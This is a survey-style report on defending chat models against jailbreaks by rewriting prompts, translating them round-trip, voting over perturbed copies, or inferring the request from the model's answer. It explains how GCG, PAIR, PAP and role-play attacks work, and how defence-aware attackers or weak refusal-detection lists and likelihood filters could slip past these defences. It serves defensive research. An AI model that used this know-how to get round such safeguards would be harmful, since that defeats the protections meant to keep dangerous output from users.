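# Input purification against jailbreaks: back-translation and multi-agent rewriting of prompts

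## What purification is meant to remove from a prompt

Input purification is a defence against prompts that get around a large language model's safety training. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for things like weapon instructions or help with fraud, and the models usually do refuse when the request is stated plainly. A jailbreak prompt is written or optimised to make the same model answer anyway. It might bury the request in a role-play, restate it in persuasive language, or add a string of characters that looks like noise. In a purification defence, a second system, often another language model, rewrites the prompt or infers what the user was asking for. The protected model's response to this cleaner text determines what the user receives.

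In *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) distinguish methods that detect and reject suspicious prompts, methods that remind the model of its safety rules, and "denoising" methods that try to weaken the adversarial part of the prompt. Purification is a denoising method. It leaves the protected model's weights unchanged and relies on that model's existing tendency to refuse harmful requests. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants the forbidden answer, whereas in prompt injection a third party plants instructions in a web page, e-mail or other text that the model reads on the user's behalf.

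### Why a disguise works

Disguising a harmful request can make a model much more likely to answer it. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested GPT-4 on 32 harmful requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming work (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests when they were sent unchanged and 75% when they were placed inside AIM, a role-play template from a jailbreak-sharing website. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused every request under that template, but for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the study's 28 attacks worked on each model.

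Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work. The first, competing objectives, is that a model is trained to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. GPT-4 answered 22% of the harmful requests when the prompt told it to open its reply with an agreeable phrase, and 6% when the required opening was a neutral greeting. The second, mismatched generalisation, is that a model learns many skills from its general training data that its much narrower safety training doesn't cover. GPT-4 could read Base64, which encodes text as a run of letters and digits, and it answered 34% of the harmful requests written that way. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer against this attack because it mostly failed to understand the encoded text.

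These explanations came from observing how closed models behave, without access to their internals. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described them as a prominent hypothesis and the underlying reasons as not sufficiently understood. Open models have since allowed more direct tests because anyone can inspect their internals.

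Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied three open chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At each token (a word or piece of a word), a model's internal state is a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these states over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and used the difference between the averages as a "harmfulness direction". They built a "refusal direction" in the same way from refused and accepted requests. At the last token of the user's text, the states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, after the formatting that closes the user's turn, they grouped mainly by whether the model refused. When the researchers asked the models whether a harmless prompt could cause harm, shifting the states along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, while shifting them along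 the refusal direction generally left it at no.

A model can carry a clear internal signal of harm and still comply. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks using role-play templates or optimised suffixes lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place. Persuasive rewrites sometimes lowered the harm signal itself. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in Llama-3.1-8B. A persona template suppressed refusal and left the harm signal intact, whereas prompts reworded by an attacker model pushed the harm signal below zero. Those reworded prompts also raised the refusal signal, yet the model still answered, so the two signals can't fully explain why a model complies. In both cases the harm signal was strong again once the model was writing its reply.

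More recent behavioural evidence on role-play comes from *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026), which tested four open models with four role-play wrappers. Depending on the model and test set, refusal rates were 41.0% to 99.4% on plain requests and 0% to 10.4% in role-play. For three of the models, the plain version also had a short system message (a standing instruction placed before the user's text) that the role-play version lacked, so the wrapper may not account for the whole drop. The fourth model, Gemma, had no system message in either condition.

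Chowdhury and colleagues also tested the wrappers' components in a separate experiment that held the system message fixed. With no persona present, adding a fictional scenario to a set of output instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the output instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. Much of the effect came from combining the components, so a rewriter might defeat such a wrapper by removing one of them, even if some of the role-play survives.

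Reworded prompts seem harder to purify because the request is no longer stated openly inside a removable wrapper. If the protected model detects little harm in the text, it may detect just as little in a tidier version. The model's answer is a better place to look for harm, which is one reason some purification defences start there. These are inferences from how the attacks work, since none of these three studies tested a rewriting defence.

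### The premise, and where it fails

Every purification defence assumes that if it recovers the clean request, the model's own training will lead the model to refuse. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume a target model that normally refuses harmful requests in ordinary wording, and they warn that their method may not work on a model that never had safety training.

Models often refuse a harmful request once it is stated plainly, as GPT-4's 3% suggests, but that figure comes from requests that the developers themselves had used to probe their models. At the bottom of Chowdhury and colleagues' range, a model refuses only 41.0% of plain requests, so a rewriter that recovers the plain request perfectly every time would still leave 59% unrefused. Purification alone can restore the level of safety a model has on undisguised requests, but cannot raise it.

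The rewriter also has to change the prompt enough to remove the disguise, but not so much that it loses the request itself, because honest users would then get answers to questions they didn't ask.

### The set-up in symbols

The notation of Wang and colleagues makes it easier to state exactly what an experiment has measured. Call the target model M and the clean request S0. An attack A takes the request and a model to work against, and produces the jailbreak prompt:

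S = A(S0, M)

The model's response to the disguised prompt S is M(S). A judge J, which may be a person, a language model or a simple text-matching rule, compares that response with the original request S0 and returns 1 if the response fulfils the request and 0 otherwise. The jailbreak has worked if J(S0, M(S)) = 1. The judge uses S0 because the disguise in S may have changed the wording too much for anyone to match the response to the attacker's intent, as *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

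A defence D turns the target model M into a defended model D∘M, and succeeds when J(S0, (D∘M)(S)) = 0. In a purification defence, D includes a step that produces a new prompt S′, either from S or from the model's answer to S. Ideally S′ means the same as S0, and the premise is that a model that refuses S0 will also refuse S′.

The formula for S hides an important choice, namely which model the attacker gets to practise on. In A(S0, M) the attacker prepares the prompt against the bare model and meets the defence only afterwards. A defence-aware attacker prepares it against the whole defended system:

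S = A(S0, D∘M)

Wang and colleagues protected Vicuna-13B, an open model with weak safety training, by having GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt first. Attack prompts developed on Vicuna alone failed 80% of the time against this defence, but the failure rate fell to 4% when the attacker could develop prompts on the defended system. They could run this harder test with only one of their attacks, because two of the others need the probability of a particular output, which is difficult to define for a chain of several models.

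### The attacks that result tables name

A handful of attacks turn up again and again in this literature, usually under their abbreviations.

- GCG adds a suffix to the request and chooses its tokens with a search guided by the model's gradients, which indicate how changes to the input would affect the output. The attacker needs access to a model's internals, but suffixes found on open models can be tried on closed ones.
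- AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm. It varies and recombines candidate prompts and keeps those that make a compliant answer most probable, so it needs the model's token probabilities.
- PAIR hands the job to a second language model, which sends a prompt to the target, reads the reply and revises the prompt. Ordinary chat access is enough.
- PAP rephrases the request with persuasion techniques.
- Fixed role-play templates, such as AIM and DAN, put any request inside the same ready-made persona and rules.

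Where the disguise lies matters most for purification. Xu and colleagues class GCG as a token-level attack, PAIR, PAP and DAN as prompt-level attacks, and AutoDAN as a mixture of the two. A GCG suffix carries no message, so almost any sensible restatement of the prompt will drop it. But a persuasive argument or a fictional setting is part of what the prompt means, so a rewriter told to preserve the meaning has some reason to keep it.

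Attacks that work through meaning still often succeed against some recent models. In Xu and colleagues' tests, PAIR succeeded 67.5% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo and PAP 62.5%. For two models released in 2025, the rates were 14.0% and 15.0% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 80.0% and 66.0% against Qwen3-235B, so a model's release year is a poor guide to how much protection it needs.

### Measures and test sets

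The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues report the defence success rate, which is one minus the attack success rate, and this report uses the term in that sense. Xu and colleagues use the same term for the proportion by which a defence reduces the attack success rate. The two measures can give very different results. GCG suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5 Turbo failed 94% of the time both with no defence and when the model checked its own answers for harm. That check scores 94% by the first definition and zero by the second, and the second is a fairer measure of what the check added.

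Results also depend on the score at which an answer counts as a jailbreak. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of most answers from 1 to 10 and counted only a 10 as a jailbreak, so an answer rated 9 counted as a success for the defence. A lower threshold would reduce their defence success rates, though it is hard to say by how much.

The harmful requests in these experiments often come from AdvBench, a public collection of 520 requests in plain language. Wang and colleagues used a subset of 50, so each request accounts for two percentage points, and a four-point difference between two defences is a difference of only two requests.

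A system that refused everything would get a perfect defence score, so researchers also have to measure how a defence affects ordinary users. One possible harm is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. XSTest is a set of harmless prompts that tend to provoke it, with questions like how to "kill the lights" in a room. Zhao and colleagues found that the internal harm signal was low for harmless prompts that their models had refused, which suggests that surface wording had triggered the refusals. A rewriter that adds alarming words to a harmless question could therefore cause it to be refused.

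MT-Bench, the other recurring test set, measures answer quality more broadly. GPT-4 rates the answers to its 80 harmless prompts from 1 to 10. Over-refusal lowers the average, but so does a rewriter that garbles the question, and you can't tell from the average alone which one caused a drop.

### Where the idea and its vocabulary come from

Purification was used to defend image classifiers before it was used to protect chatbots. Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures with small, deliberate changes that a person would barely notice but that cause the classifier to give the wrong label. One defence passes each picture through a generative model that restores a clean-looking version before it is classified. Researchers applied the same idea to text classifiers by masking words in the input and having a language model fill them in again. To defend against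 jailbreaks, *DiffTextPure* cleans prompts before they reach a chat model, using an approach borrowed from diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step and had already worked as a defence for images.

The analogy with adversarial images has limits. As Wei and colleagues note, an ordinary adversarial example is meant to cause an error, while a jailbreak is meant to elicit output that the model can produce but has been trained to withhold. The change to an image is also meaningless, so removing it loses no content. The same is largely true of a GCG suffix, but not of a role-play, because its text carries meaning.

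"Back-translation" has two senses in this field. In the older sense, from machine translation, it means translating a text into another language and then back into the original. This may remove odd wording from a prompt, and this report calls it round-trip translation. Wang and colleagues use the word for a method in which a language model infers a request from the target model's answer, and the target model then receives that inferred request and can refuse it. This report calls that method response backtranslation. It starts from text that the attacker can influence only indirectly, rather than from the attacker's own prompt.

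## Rewriting the prompt: paraphrase, round-trip translation and voting over several rewrites

The most direct way to purify a prompt is to have a rewriter restate it and give the target model only the restatement. A jailbreak's disguise then works only if it survives the rewriting. Researchers have tried rewriting prompts with chat models, translation systems and random typing errors. Some methods produce one new version of the prompt, while others produce about ten and take a vote over the target model's answers.

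### Paraphrasing with a second model

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) adapted the idea from the image defences described earlier. They reasoned that a paraphraser would keep the meaning of an ordinary instruction but would rarely copy a finely tuned string of tokens accurately enough for it to still work.

In their version, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrites the prompt. It receives the instruction "paraphrase the following sentences:" followed by the entire prompt, including anything the attacker has added, and writes at most 100 tokens. The target model receives only this paraphrase, as though the user had typed it.

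Jain and colleagues tested paraphrasing against 20-token GCG suffixes that they optimised on two open models, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B. With no defence, Vicuna answered 79% of the harmful requests carrying a suffix. Paraphrasing reduced this to 5%, the same rate as for requests without a suffix. Guanaco's rate fell from 96% to 33%, close to its 31% without a suffix.

A third model, Alpaca-7B, had very little protection even without an attack and answered 95% of plain requests. Paraphrasing reduced its rate under attack only from 96% to 88%. This is below the rate for plain requests because GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt, and Alpaca then received an apology instead of the request. An attacker may therefore have to get past the safety training of two models. But the second model requires more computation and needs protection of its own, according to *Smoothed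 Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025). Jain and colleagues showed that an attacker with full access to the paraphraser can make it output a chosen adversarial string.

Paraphrasing also worsens answers to harmless prompts. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to ordinary instructions with reference answers, quality fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Jain and colleagues suspected that part of the loss came from GPT-3.5 Turbo occasionally answering an instruction instead of paraphrasing it. Vicuna then received an answer without a question and thanked the user for the information. The 100-token limit may also have hurt longer instructions. *LightDefense* (2025), which tested paraphrasing as a baseline, used a later version of the instruction that tells the paraphraser to output only the paraphrase. This should make stray answers less common,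 but the paraphraser can still lose details.

Because paraphrasing lowers the quality of answers, Jain and colleagues thought it most realistic in combination with a detector, so that only suspicious prompts are rewritten. Their detector measured perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable. It caught nearly every GCG prompt, but it also flagged between 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions. Refusing that many honest requests would be unacceptable, whereas paraphrasing them would only make the answers somewhat worse. However, a jailbreak written in fluent English would not look improbable, so it would skip the paraphraser.

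The same study tried a gentler change called retokenisation, which keeps the text the same but splits it into different tokens. For example, the model might read "studying" as "study" and "ing". At the setting that worked best, breaking up tokens at random cut the GCG success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%. But Vicuna also answered more of the harmful requests that had no suffix, 11% instead of 6%. The researchers suggested that safety training works less well on unusual tokens. Similarly, a rewriter that turns a prompt into unusual text could remove the attack but also make the model less likely to refuse.

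### Round-trip translation

*Round Trip Translation Defence against Large Language Model Jailbreaking Attacks* (Yung, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2024) addresses attacks in readable English, mainly those generated by PAIR, rather than optimised suffixes. The defence uses Google Translate to translate the prompt into three languages in turn, all from outside English's Indo-European family, and then back into English. The target model receives only the final English text. Google Translate takes no written instruction in this set-up, so it should be less likely than a chat model to answer the prompt or refuse to process it.

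Researchers had already used round-trip translation against attacks that make small changes to a text to fool a language model. According to *Lost In Translation* (2023), it reduced the performance of six such attacks by 66% on average. The paper also presented a method for creating attacks that survive translation, so the defence had a known weakness before anyone applied it to jailbreaks.

Yung and colleagues hypothesise that translation replaces specific or unusual wording with more common terms, which a safety-trained model recognises more easily. In their example, "driving while under the influence" came back as "drunk driving". Languages less closely related to English should strengthen the effect, because the translator has to use more general terms.

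To test this, they translated 50 PAIR prompts for each of four models and averaged the results over ten sets of translations. The translated prompts were 6–7% shorter than the originals and contained almost 20% fewer words from outside the Oxford 3000, a list of common English words. Both changes fit the hypothesis, but they only show that the wording became simpler. They didn't check whether the models were more likely to refuse the prompts that had lost more of their uncommon words. Translation could equally defeat an attack by blurring its fictional scenario or losing an instruction about how the answer should begin.

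The main experiment used PAIR prompts against Vicuna, with these attack success rates:

| Translation route | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No translation | 0.98 |
| One randomly chosen language | 0.52 |
| Three randomly chosen languages | about 0.31 |
| Three non-Indo-European languages | 0.26 |

Translating the prompt through a single language produced most of the effect. Translating through three non-Indo-European languages worked as well as translating through five random languages, and the results varied less between repetitions than with three random languages.

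Yung and colleagues summarize their results with an "attack mitigation" of 0.72, which doesn't match the formula they print. The formula divides the number of attacks that still succeed by the number that succeeded originally, so it gives the share of attacks that survive, 0.26 / 0.98, or about 0.27. The 0.72 is the absolute drop, 0.98 − 0.26. Most readers would understand mitigation as the relative reduction, which is 0.72 / 0.98, or about 73%. The absolute and relative figures are close enough here that the conclusion hardly changes, but they would differ more for an attack with a lower starting rate. An attack that fell from 0.40 to 0.10 would show an absolute drop of 0.30 and a relative reduction of 75%.

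The undefended success rate also varies within the paper: it is 0.98 in the translation experiment but 0.92 in the comparison with SmoothLLM, a rival defence that reduced PAIR's success rate to around 0.5. Yung and colleagues say that translation almost doubled SmoothLLM's performance, and about half as many attacks did survive translation as survived SmoothLLM. But translation removed 73% of successful attacks and SmoothLLM removed about 46%, which makes translation about 1.6 times as effective by that measure. Even this comparison is rough, because the different starting rates suggest that the two defences faced different batches of prompts.

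Translation also worked on other targets, with an average mitigation of 70% across Vicuna, GPT-4, Llama 2 and PaLM 2, and over 70% against GCG suffixes on Vicuna. It did 10% to 30% better than several kinds of rewriting by GPT-4, including paraphrasing and swapping in synonyms. GPT-4 sometimes returned the original text unchanged, and the researchers had to check its rewrites by hand, a step that a live system would not have.

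To measure how translation affects harmless prompts, Yung and colleagues gave 500 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K test set to GPT-4. It solved 435 of the original problems (87.0%) and 357 of the translated ones (71.4%). They describe the impact as low, but losing about 18% of correct answers would be hard to justify for a defence that processes every prompt.

Maths problems are a demanding test of rewriting because changing one quantity or relation makes the answer wrong. Rewriting would probably damage casual questions less. It might damage code, legal wording and exact quotations just as much, but the study didn't test them.

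### Random character changes and a vote

A single rewrite can fail by chance, so *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) alters many copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote over the model's answers. It changes characters without regard to meaning. The paper found that changing a small percentage of the characters in a GCG suffix often cuts the suffix's success rate by more than a factor of ten.

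SmoothLLM copies the prompt N times and alters q% of the characters in each copy. It can insert random characters, swap existing ones for random ones, or overwrite one continuous patch. The changes fall anywhere in the prompt, since the defence doesn't know whether there is a suffix or where it starts. The target model M answers each altered copy, Q1 to QN, and a judge function JB returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. The vote V is then

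V = 1 if (1/N) Σ JB(M(Qj)) > γ, and V = 0 otherwise

with γ normally set to 1/2. SmoothLLM returns one of the answers that agree with the vote. The judge here is part of the defence and has to work on live traffic, so it can't compare an answer with the attacker's plain request in the way an evaluator can.

Let α be the probability that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. If the copies are independent, the probability that the vote gives a safe result is

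P(safe) = Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N

With ten copies, this comes to 99.4% when α = 0.8 but only 15% when α = 0.3, which is worse than using a single copy. Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so it helps only when the alterations defeat the attack more often than not.

Robey and colleagues derive α from the assumption that an attack fails exactly when at least k characters of its suffix have changed, which they call k-instability. In their experiments on Llama 2, the average attack prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Altering 10% of such a prompt changes 16 characters, on average about nine of them in the suffix. That is usually enough to make the attack fail if k is 2 or 5, but less reliably if k is 8.

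The assumption is strong. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) restates it as a requirement that every suffix differing from the original in k or more places must fail. A second working suffix of the same length that differs in that many places would violate it. Random typing errors are very unlikely to produce such a suffix, so the calculation may still be a fair approximation for GCG. It does not apply to role-play or persuasive arguments, which have no fragile suffix to disrupt.

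The experimental results show the same division. GCG succeeded against Vicuna 98% of the time with no defence. SmoothLLM reduced this to 13.9% with two copies that each had 10% of their characters swapped, and to below 1% with more than six copies. Against PAIR, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but Robey and colleagues report a 29-fold reduction on GPT-3.5.

Altering characters also makes harmless prompts harder to read. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Vicuna's accuracy fell from 77.4% to 71.9% when SmoothLLM altered 5% of the characters, and higher percentages generally reduced it further. After heavy alteration, the target model sometimes replied that the question was a series of unrelated words. Some judges count such a reply as a successful jailbreak because it isn't a standard refusal, which can distort the measured success rate.

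To avoid the loss in quality, Robey and colleagues describe a variant that raises γ to (N − 1)/N, so that V is 1 only if every copy produces a harmful answer. When V is 0, the variant returns the model's answer to the original prompt. They report that it matched the undefended model on an instruction-following test and stayed about as robust as before. The printed rule can't produce that robustness, however, because if an attack works on the original prompt but fails on all the altered copies, V is 0 and the user receives the answer to the intact attack. Their experiments presumably used a different rule.

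### Voting over rewrites that keep the meaning

The SmoothLLM paper suggested replacing typing errors with paraphrases, and all four of its authors joined the team that tried it. Ji, Hou and colleagues introduced the method in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) and published a larger evaluation under the same title in 2025.

Semantic smoothing keeps the copies and the vote but alters each copy with one of seven rewrites:

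- correcting spelling and grammar
- putting all verbs into the past tense
- replacing verbs and nouns with synonyms
- translating the prompt into French
- summarising it
- paraphrasing it
- laying it out as a formatted document with headings

The target model rewrites the prompt itself, following a separate instruction for each type of rewrite. A prompt translated into French stays in French, and the defence asks the model to answer in English. The model then answers ten rewritten copies. GPT-3.5 Turbo classifies each answer as compliance or refusal, and the defence returns a random answer from the majority.

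Different rewrites work against different attacks. Correcting the spelling disrupts a GCG suffix but barely changes a fluent PAIR prompt. A summary might drop the fictional setting that a PAIR prompt relies on, but it may still leave much of the disguise in place. In one published example, the summary removed the claim that crime was legal in the story but kept the fictional character and the instruction to begin with an agreeable phrase.

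Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small policy network to choose the rewrites. It consists of an existing sentence encoder, which turns text into numbers, and one additional layer that gives each rewrite a probability. Training maximises the sum of two average rewards:

E[−R(M(T(S)))] over jailbreak prompts S + E[C(M(T(x)))] over harmless prompts x

T is the chosen rewrite. R is 1 if the model complies and −1 if it refuses, and C is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The policy earns reward when the model refuses attacks and answers other prompts well. The training set had only 50 prompts each from GCG, PAIR and an instruction-following test. Training teaches the policy only which rewrite to choose and leaves the model that carries it out unchanged.

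In the 2024 version's analysis, the learned policy favoured summaries and formatted layouts for jailbreak prompts, and spelling corrections and tense changes for harmless ones. In effect, the policy works partly as a detector, editing a prompt more heavily when it resembles a jailbreak. An attack that resembled a harmless prompt would probably get only a light edit.

The table gives results for Vicuna-13B from the 2025 version. The attacker prepared all the prompts against the undefended model, for 150 harmful requests. The PromptRS attack improves a jailbreak prompt by random search.

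| Defence | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) | PromptRS success (%) | AlpacaEval score (%) | PIQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 86.9 | 68.4 |
| One paraphrase by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 42.0 | 56.0 | 72.2 | 34.8 |
| SmoothLLM, ten copies, 10% swapped | 2.7 | 50.0 | 57.3 | 58.7 | 25.6 |
| Ten spelling corrections | 16.7 | 56.7 | 54.7 | 81.9 | 66.8 |
| Ten French translations | 10.7 | 49.3 | 48.7 | 65.7 | 54.8 |
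| Ten paraphrases | 15.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 76.0 | 49.6 |
| Ten summaries | 5.3 | 26.7 | 32.0 | 63.1 | 58.4 |
| Ten rewrites chosen by the policy | 4.0 | 22.0 | 28.7 | 84.4 | 67.4 |

Ten paraphrases protected Vicuna from PAIR no better than one. Vicuna wrote the ten and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the one, but the pattern was similar when GPT-3.5 Turbo was both target and rewriter. PAIR then succeeded 42.7% of the time with one paraphrase and 38.7% with ten. The voting formula would give this result if a paraphrase nearly always breaks some attacks and nearly always preserves others. In that case, adding more rewrites of the same kind helps little, and the type of rewrite matters more than the number.

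Summaries gave the best protection of any single rewrite, but they reduced Vicuna's AlpacaEval score from 86.9% to 63.1%. The policy avoided most of this loss by saving its rougher rewrites for suspicious prompts. It also protected against PromptRS, an attack it had not trained on. One detection method, which deletes tokens from the end of the prompt and checks each remaining piece for harm, did better against attacks. It held PAIR's success rate to 15.3%, but AlpacaEval fell to 62.8%.

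The benefit depends on how well the target model can rewrite. Llama 2 followed the rewriting instructions less faithfully, and its score on the instruction-following test fell from 44.7% to 31.1% even with the policy. Ji and colleagues found that SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success on GPT-3.5 Turbo by a little more than half, from 76.0% to 33.7%, far less than the 29-fold reduction reported originally.

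GPT-3.5 Turbo both judged the votes and scored the final answers, so an answer that misled it might have counted as safe both times. A separate scoring method using GPT-4 largely resolves this concern. On its scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a complete jailbreak, PAIR's average score against Vicuna fell from 0.94 to 0.18 under the policy.

Ji and colleagues also ran attacks directly against the defended models. In this experiment, PAIR succeeded against Vicuna 74.7% of the time with no defence, 65.3% with a single paraphrase and 36.0% with the policy. A paraphrase on its own therefore did very little against an attacker who can keep revising the prompt, while the policy roughly halved the success rate.

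Even these attacks may not have been the strongest available. PromptRS succeeded 22.7% of the time when it searched against the policy-defended Vicuna, but 28.7% when the researchers instead reused prompts prepared for the undefended model.

Voting is also slow. On one GPU, Vicuna-13B averaged 0.71 seconds per GCG prompt with no defence, 1.74 seconds with a single paraphrase, about 7.8 seconds with SmoothLLM and 51.38 seconds with the policy. With four GPUs in parallel, the policy took 3.41 seconds and the undefended model took 0.24. That delay may be tolerable in a chat window, but the provider still has to pay for ten rewrites, ten answers and ten judgements per prompt.

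The rewrites also suggest that a GCG suffix may carry some meaning. Jain and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped the suffix in most cases, but Ji and colleagues got a different result when they had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts. Vicuna removed the suffix in 17 prompts. In the other 83, it turned the suffix into a readable instruction, such as a request for a certain output format, computer code or a cheerful tone.

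These readings had some basis. Human evaluators saw an answer produced by a GCG prompt and picked the matching paraphrase from two candidates with different suffixes. They chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A suffix can apparently carry some meaning for the model that a person can't see, and a rewriter may put that meaning into plain English instead of deleting it. The attacks still mostly failed after paraphrasing, so the plain-English version seems much weaker than the original string.

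The larger evaluation appeared in December 2025, but its target models were Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. It tests the 2023 generation more thoroughly, and its percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for current models. A newer model might write more accurate summaries and translations, which would distort honest users' prompts less but could also preserve more of the persuasive framing that disguises a harmful request.

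### Denoising the prompt or adding a warning

DiffTextPure, the diffusion-based defence mentioned earlier, corrupts the prompt at random and then has a language model reconstruct a clean text from what remains. SmoothLLM also damages the prompt at random, but DiffTextPure repairs it before the target model reads it. The repair should work best against optimised suffixes, because a language model is unlikely to restore an improbable string. A fluent role-play is probable text, so the model may restore it along with the request.

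BlueSuffix, a defence for models that accept images as well as text, includes a text purifier that keeps the user's prompt and adds a warning to it. Honest users lose less than they would if the prompt were rewritten, because their own words still reach the target model. But the attacker's disguise also reaches the model, so the defence depends on the warning influencing the model more than the disguise does. The purifier is therefore closer to methods that remind a model of its safety rules than to paraphrasing or translation.

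## Inferring the prompt from the model's answer

Response backtranslation infers the request from the target model's answer, then tests whether the model refuses the inferred request. A rewriter instead starts from the attacker's own text, and a fluently written disguise can survive the rewriting.

The method relies on the fact that a jailbreak only helps an attacker if it produces a useful answer. A prompt can present a burglary as a scene in a novel, but if the answer contains a workable plan, a reader can usually tell what the user wanted without seeing the prompt.

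### The procedure, step by step

Wang and colleagues present their method as a short algorithm. As before, M is the target model and S is the user's prompt. B is the model that guesses the request, and R is a fixed refusal message.

1. M answers the prompt: O = M(S).
2. If O is already a refusal, the user receives R and the procedure ends.
3. Otherwise, B infers a request from the answer: S′ = B(O).
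4. A filter checks whether S′ fits O. If it doesn't, the user receives O.
5. M answers the inferred request: O′ = M(S′).
6. If O′ is a refusal, the user receives R. If not, the user receives O.

B, which doesn't see the original prompt, is instructed to guess the request behind the answer and to give the most harmful one if several are possible. The second answer, O′, only tests whether M refuses, so the user always receives either R or M's first answer.

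In one of the paper's examples, the clean request was for a plan to steal from a charity. PAIR turned it into a role-play about a criminal mastermind planning a heist, with placeholders for the target and the amount, and told the model how to begin its reply. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the plan, and did so again after SmoothLLM added typos to the prompt. Paraphrasing the prompt didn't prevent this either, because the paraphrase kept the criminal role and the instruction about how to begin. B inferred the request "Steal from a high-value target" from the original answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused this request, so the user received R.

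The inferred request omitted the charity, but this did no harm because S′ only has to be close enough to the clean request for M to refuse it. A paraphrase has to be more accurate because the target model answers it and honest users receive that answer.

In another example, the GCG suffix happened to contain the word "website". Vicuna responded with a plan for attacking a charity's website, and the inferred request mentioned the website too. Any meaning in a suffix can therefore reach the inferred request through the answer. Vicuna refused the inferred request, which didn't contain the suffix itself.

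### Why the researchers work from the answer

Wang and colleagues mainly argue that the inferred request is harder to manipulate than a paraphrase of the prompt, because an attacker writes the prompt but can influence the answer only through the target model. The attacker could still manipulate the inferred request by asking for an answer in a form that B misreads, such as a cipher.

They also argue that their method relies only on the target model's existing ability to refuse a plainly worded request. To test this, they compared it with a self-check in which the target model rated the harmfulness of its own answer from 1 to 10. Llama 2 and Vicuna gave inaccurate ratings and marked most harmless material as unethical or illegal. They had to set the cut-off for these two models at 10 to avoid refusing ordinary users, and the self-check then missed most attacks on Vicuna. A newer model might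 judge its own answers better, which would weaken this argument.

To detect refusals, Wang and colleagues' code searches the text for any of 28 phrases, including "I cannot" and "As an AI" but also the single words "illegal" and "unethical". The first answer goes through the same search, so a correct answer to a question about employment law could be replaced by R because it contains the word "illegal". A harmful answer that includes a warning about the law would be blocked in the same way, before B infers a request. The published success rates don't separate these cases from those in which the inferred request changed the outcome.

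The list can also miss refusals. "I can't help with that" contains none of the 28 phrases, so if M refused the inferred request in those words, the user would receive the original harmful answer. An independent version of the method, panda-guard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.back_translate*, searches for only three phrases in the first answer and four in the second. Anyone who applies either version to a newer model needs to check how that model words its refusals. Otherwise, missed refusals may make the measured protection too low, however well the inference works.

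### Filtering out bad guesses

B sometimes infers a request that doesn't match the answer. If the target model refuses this mistaken request, an honest user loses a good answer. The filter in step 4 is meant to prevent this by measuring how probable the answer would have been if the user had really sent S′:

l = (1/N) Σ log P_M(O_i | S′, O_1, …, O_(i−1)), summed from i = 1 to N

O_i is the i-th token of the answer, and P_M is the probability that the target model gives to that token after reading the inferred request and the earlier tokens. The score l is the average log-likelihood of the first N tokens, and Wang and colleagues set N to 150. If l is no higher than a threshold γ, they treat the inferred request as wrong and return the original answer.

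Their main experiments use γ = −2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token (the geometric mean). At γ = −1.0, the figure is about 37%, so more guesses fail the test. They measured the effect with Vicuna-13B as the target, using PAIR prompts prepared without the defence and the harmless prompts of MT-Bench:

| Threshold γ | Defence success rate | MT-Bench quality (1–10) |
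|---|---|---|
| No defence | 8% | 6.80 |
| No filter | 94% | 6.11 |
| −2.0 | 94% | 6.34 |
| −1.0 | 90% | 6.40 |

At −2.0, the filter recovered about a third of the lost quality with no measured loss of protection. The stricter setting gained another 0.06 points of quality and let through two more of the 50 attacks.

The length of the window probably keeps the filter from rejecting correct guesses. If B recovers the harmful request exactly, a safety-trained model would be expected to refuse it, so a compliant answer ought to look improbable. But suppose that only the first five tokens of that answer are very improbable, each with a log-probability of −10. Over 150 tokens, they lower the average by only about 0.33, and the rest of the answer can be quite predictable once it is under way. Over ten tokens, they would lower the average by 5, and the filter would reject the correct guess.

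Attackers might also exploit the filter, because when it rejects a guess, the user receives the original answer unchecked. An attack that made the model write in a very unusual style might push l below the threshold. The PAIR prompts in this test were not designed to do that, since PAIR had prepared them against the undefended model.

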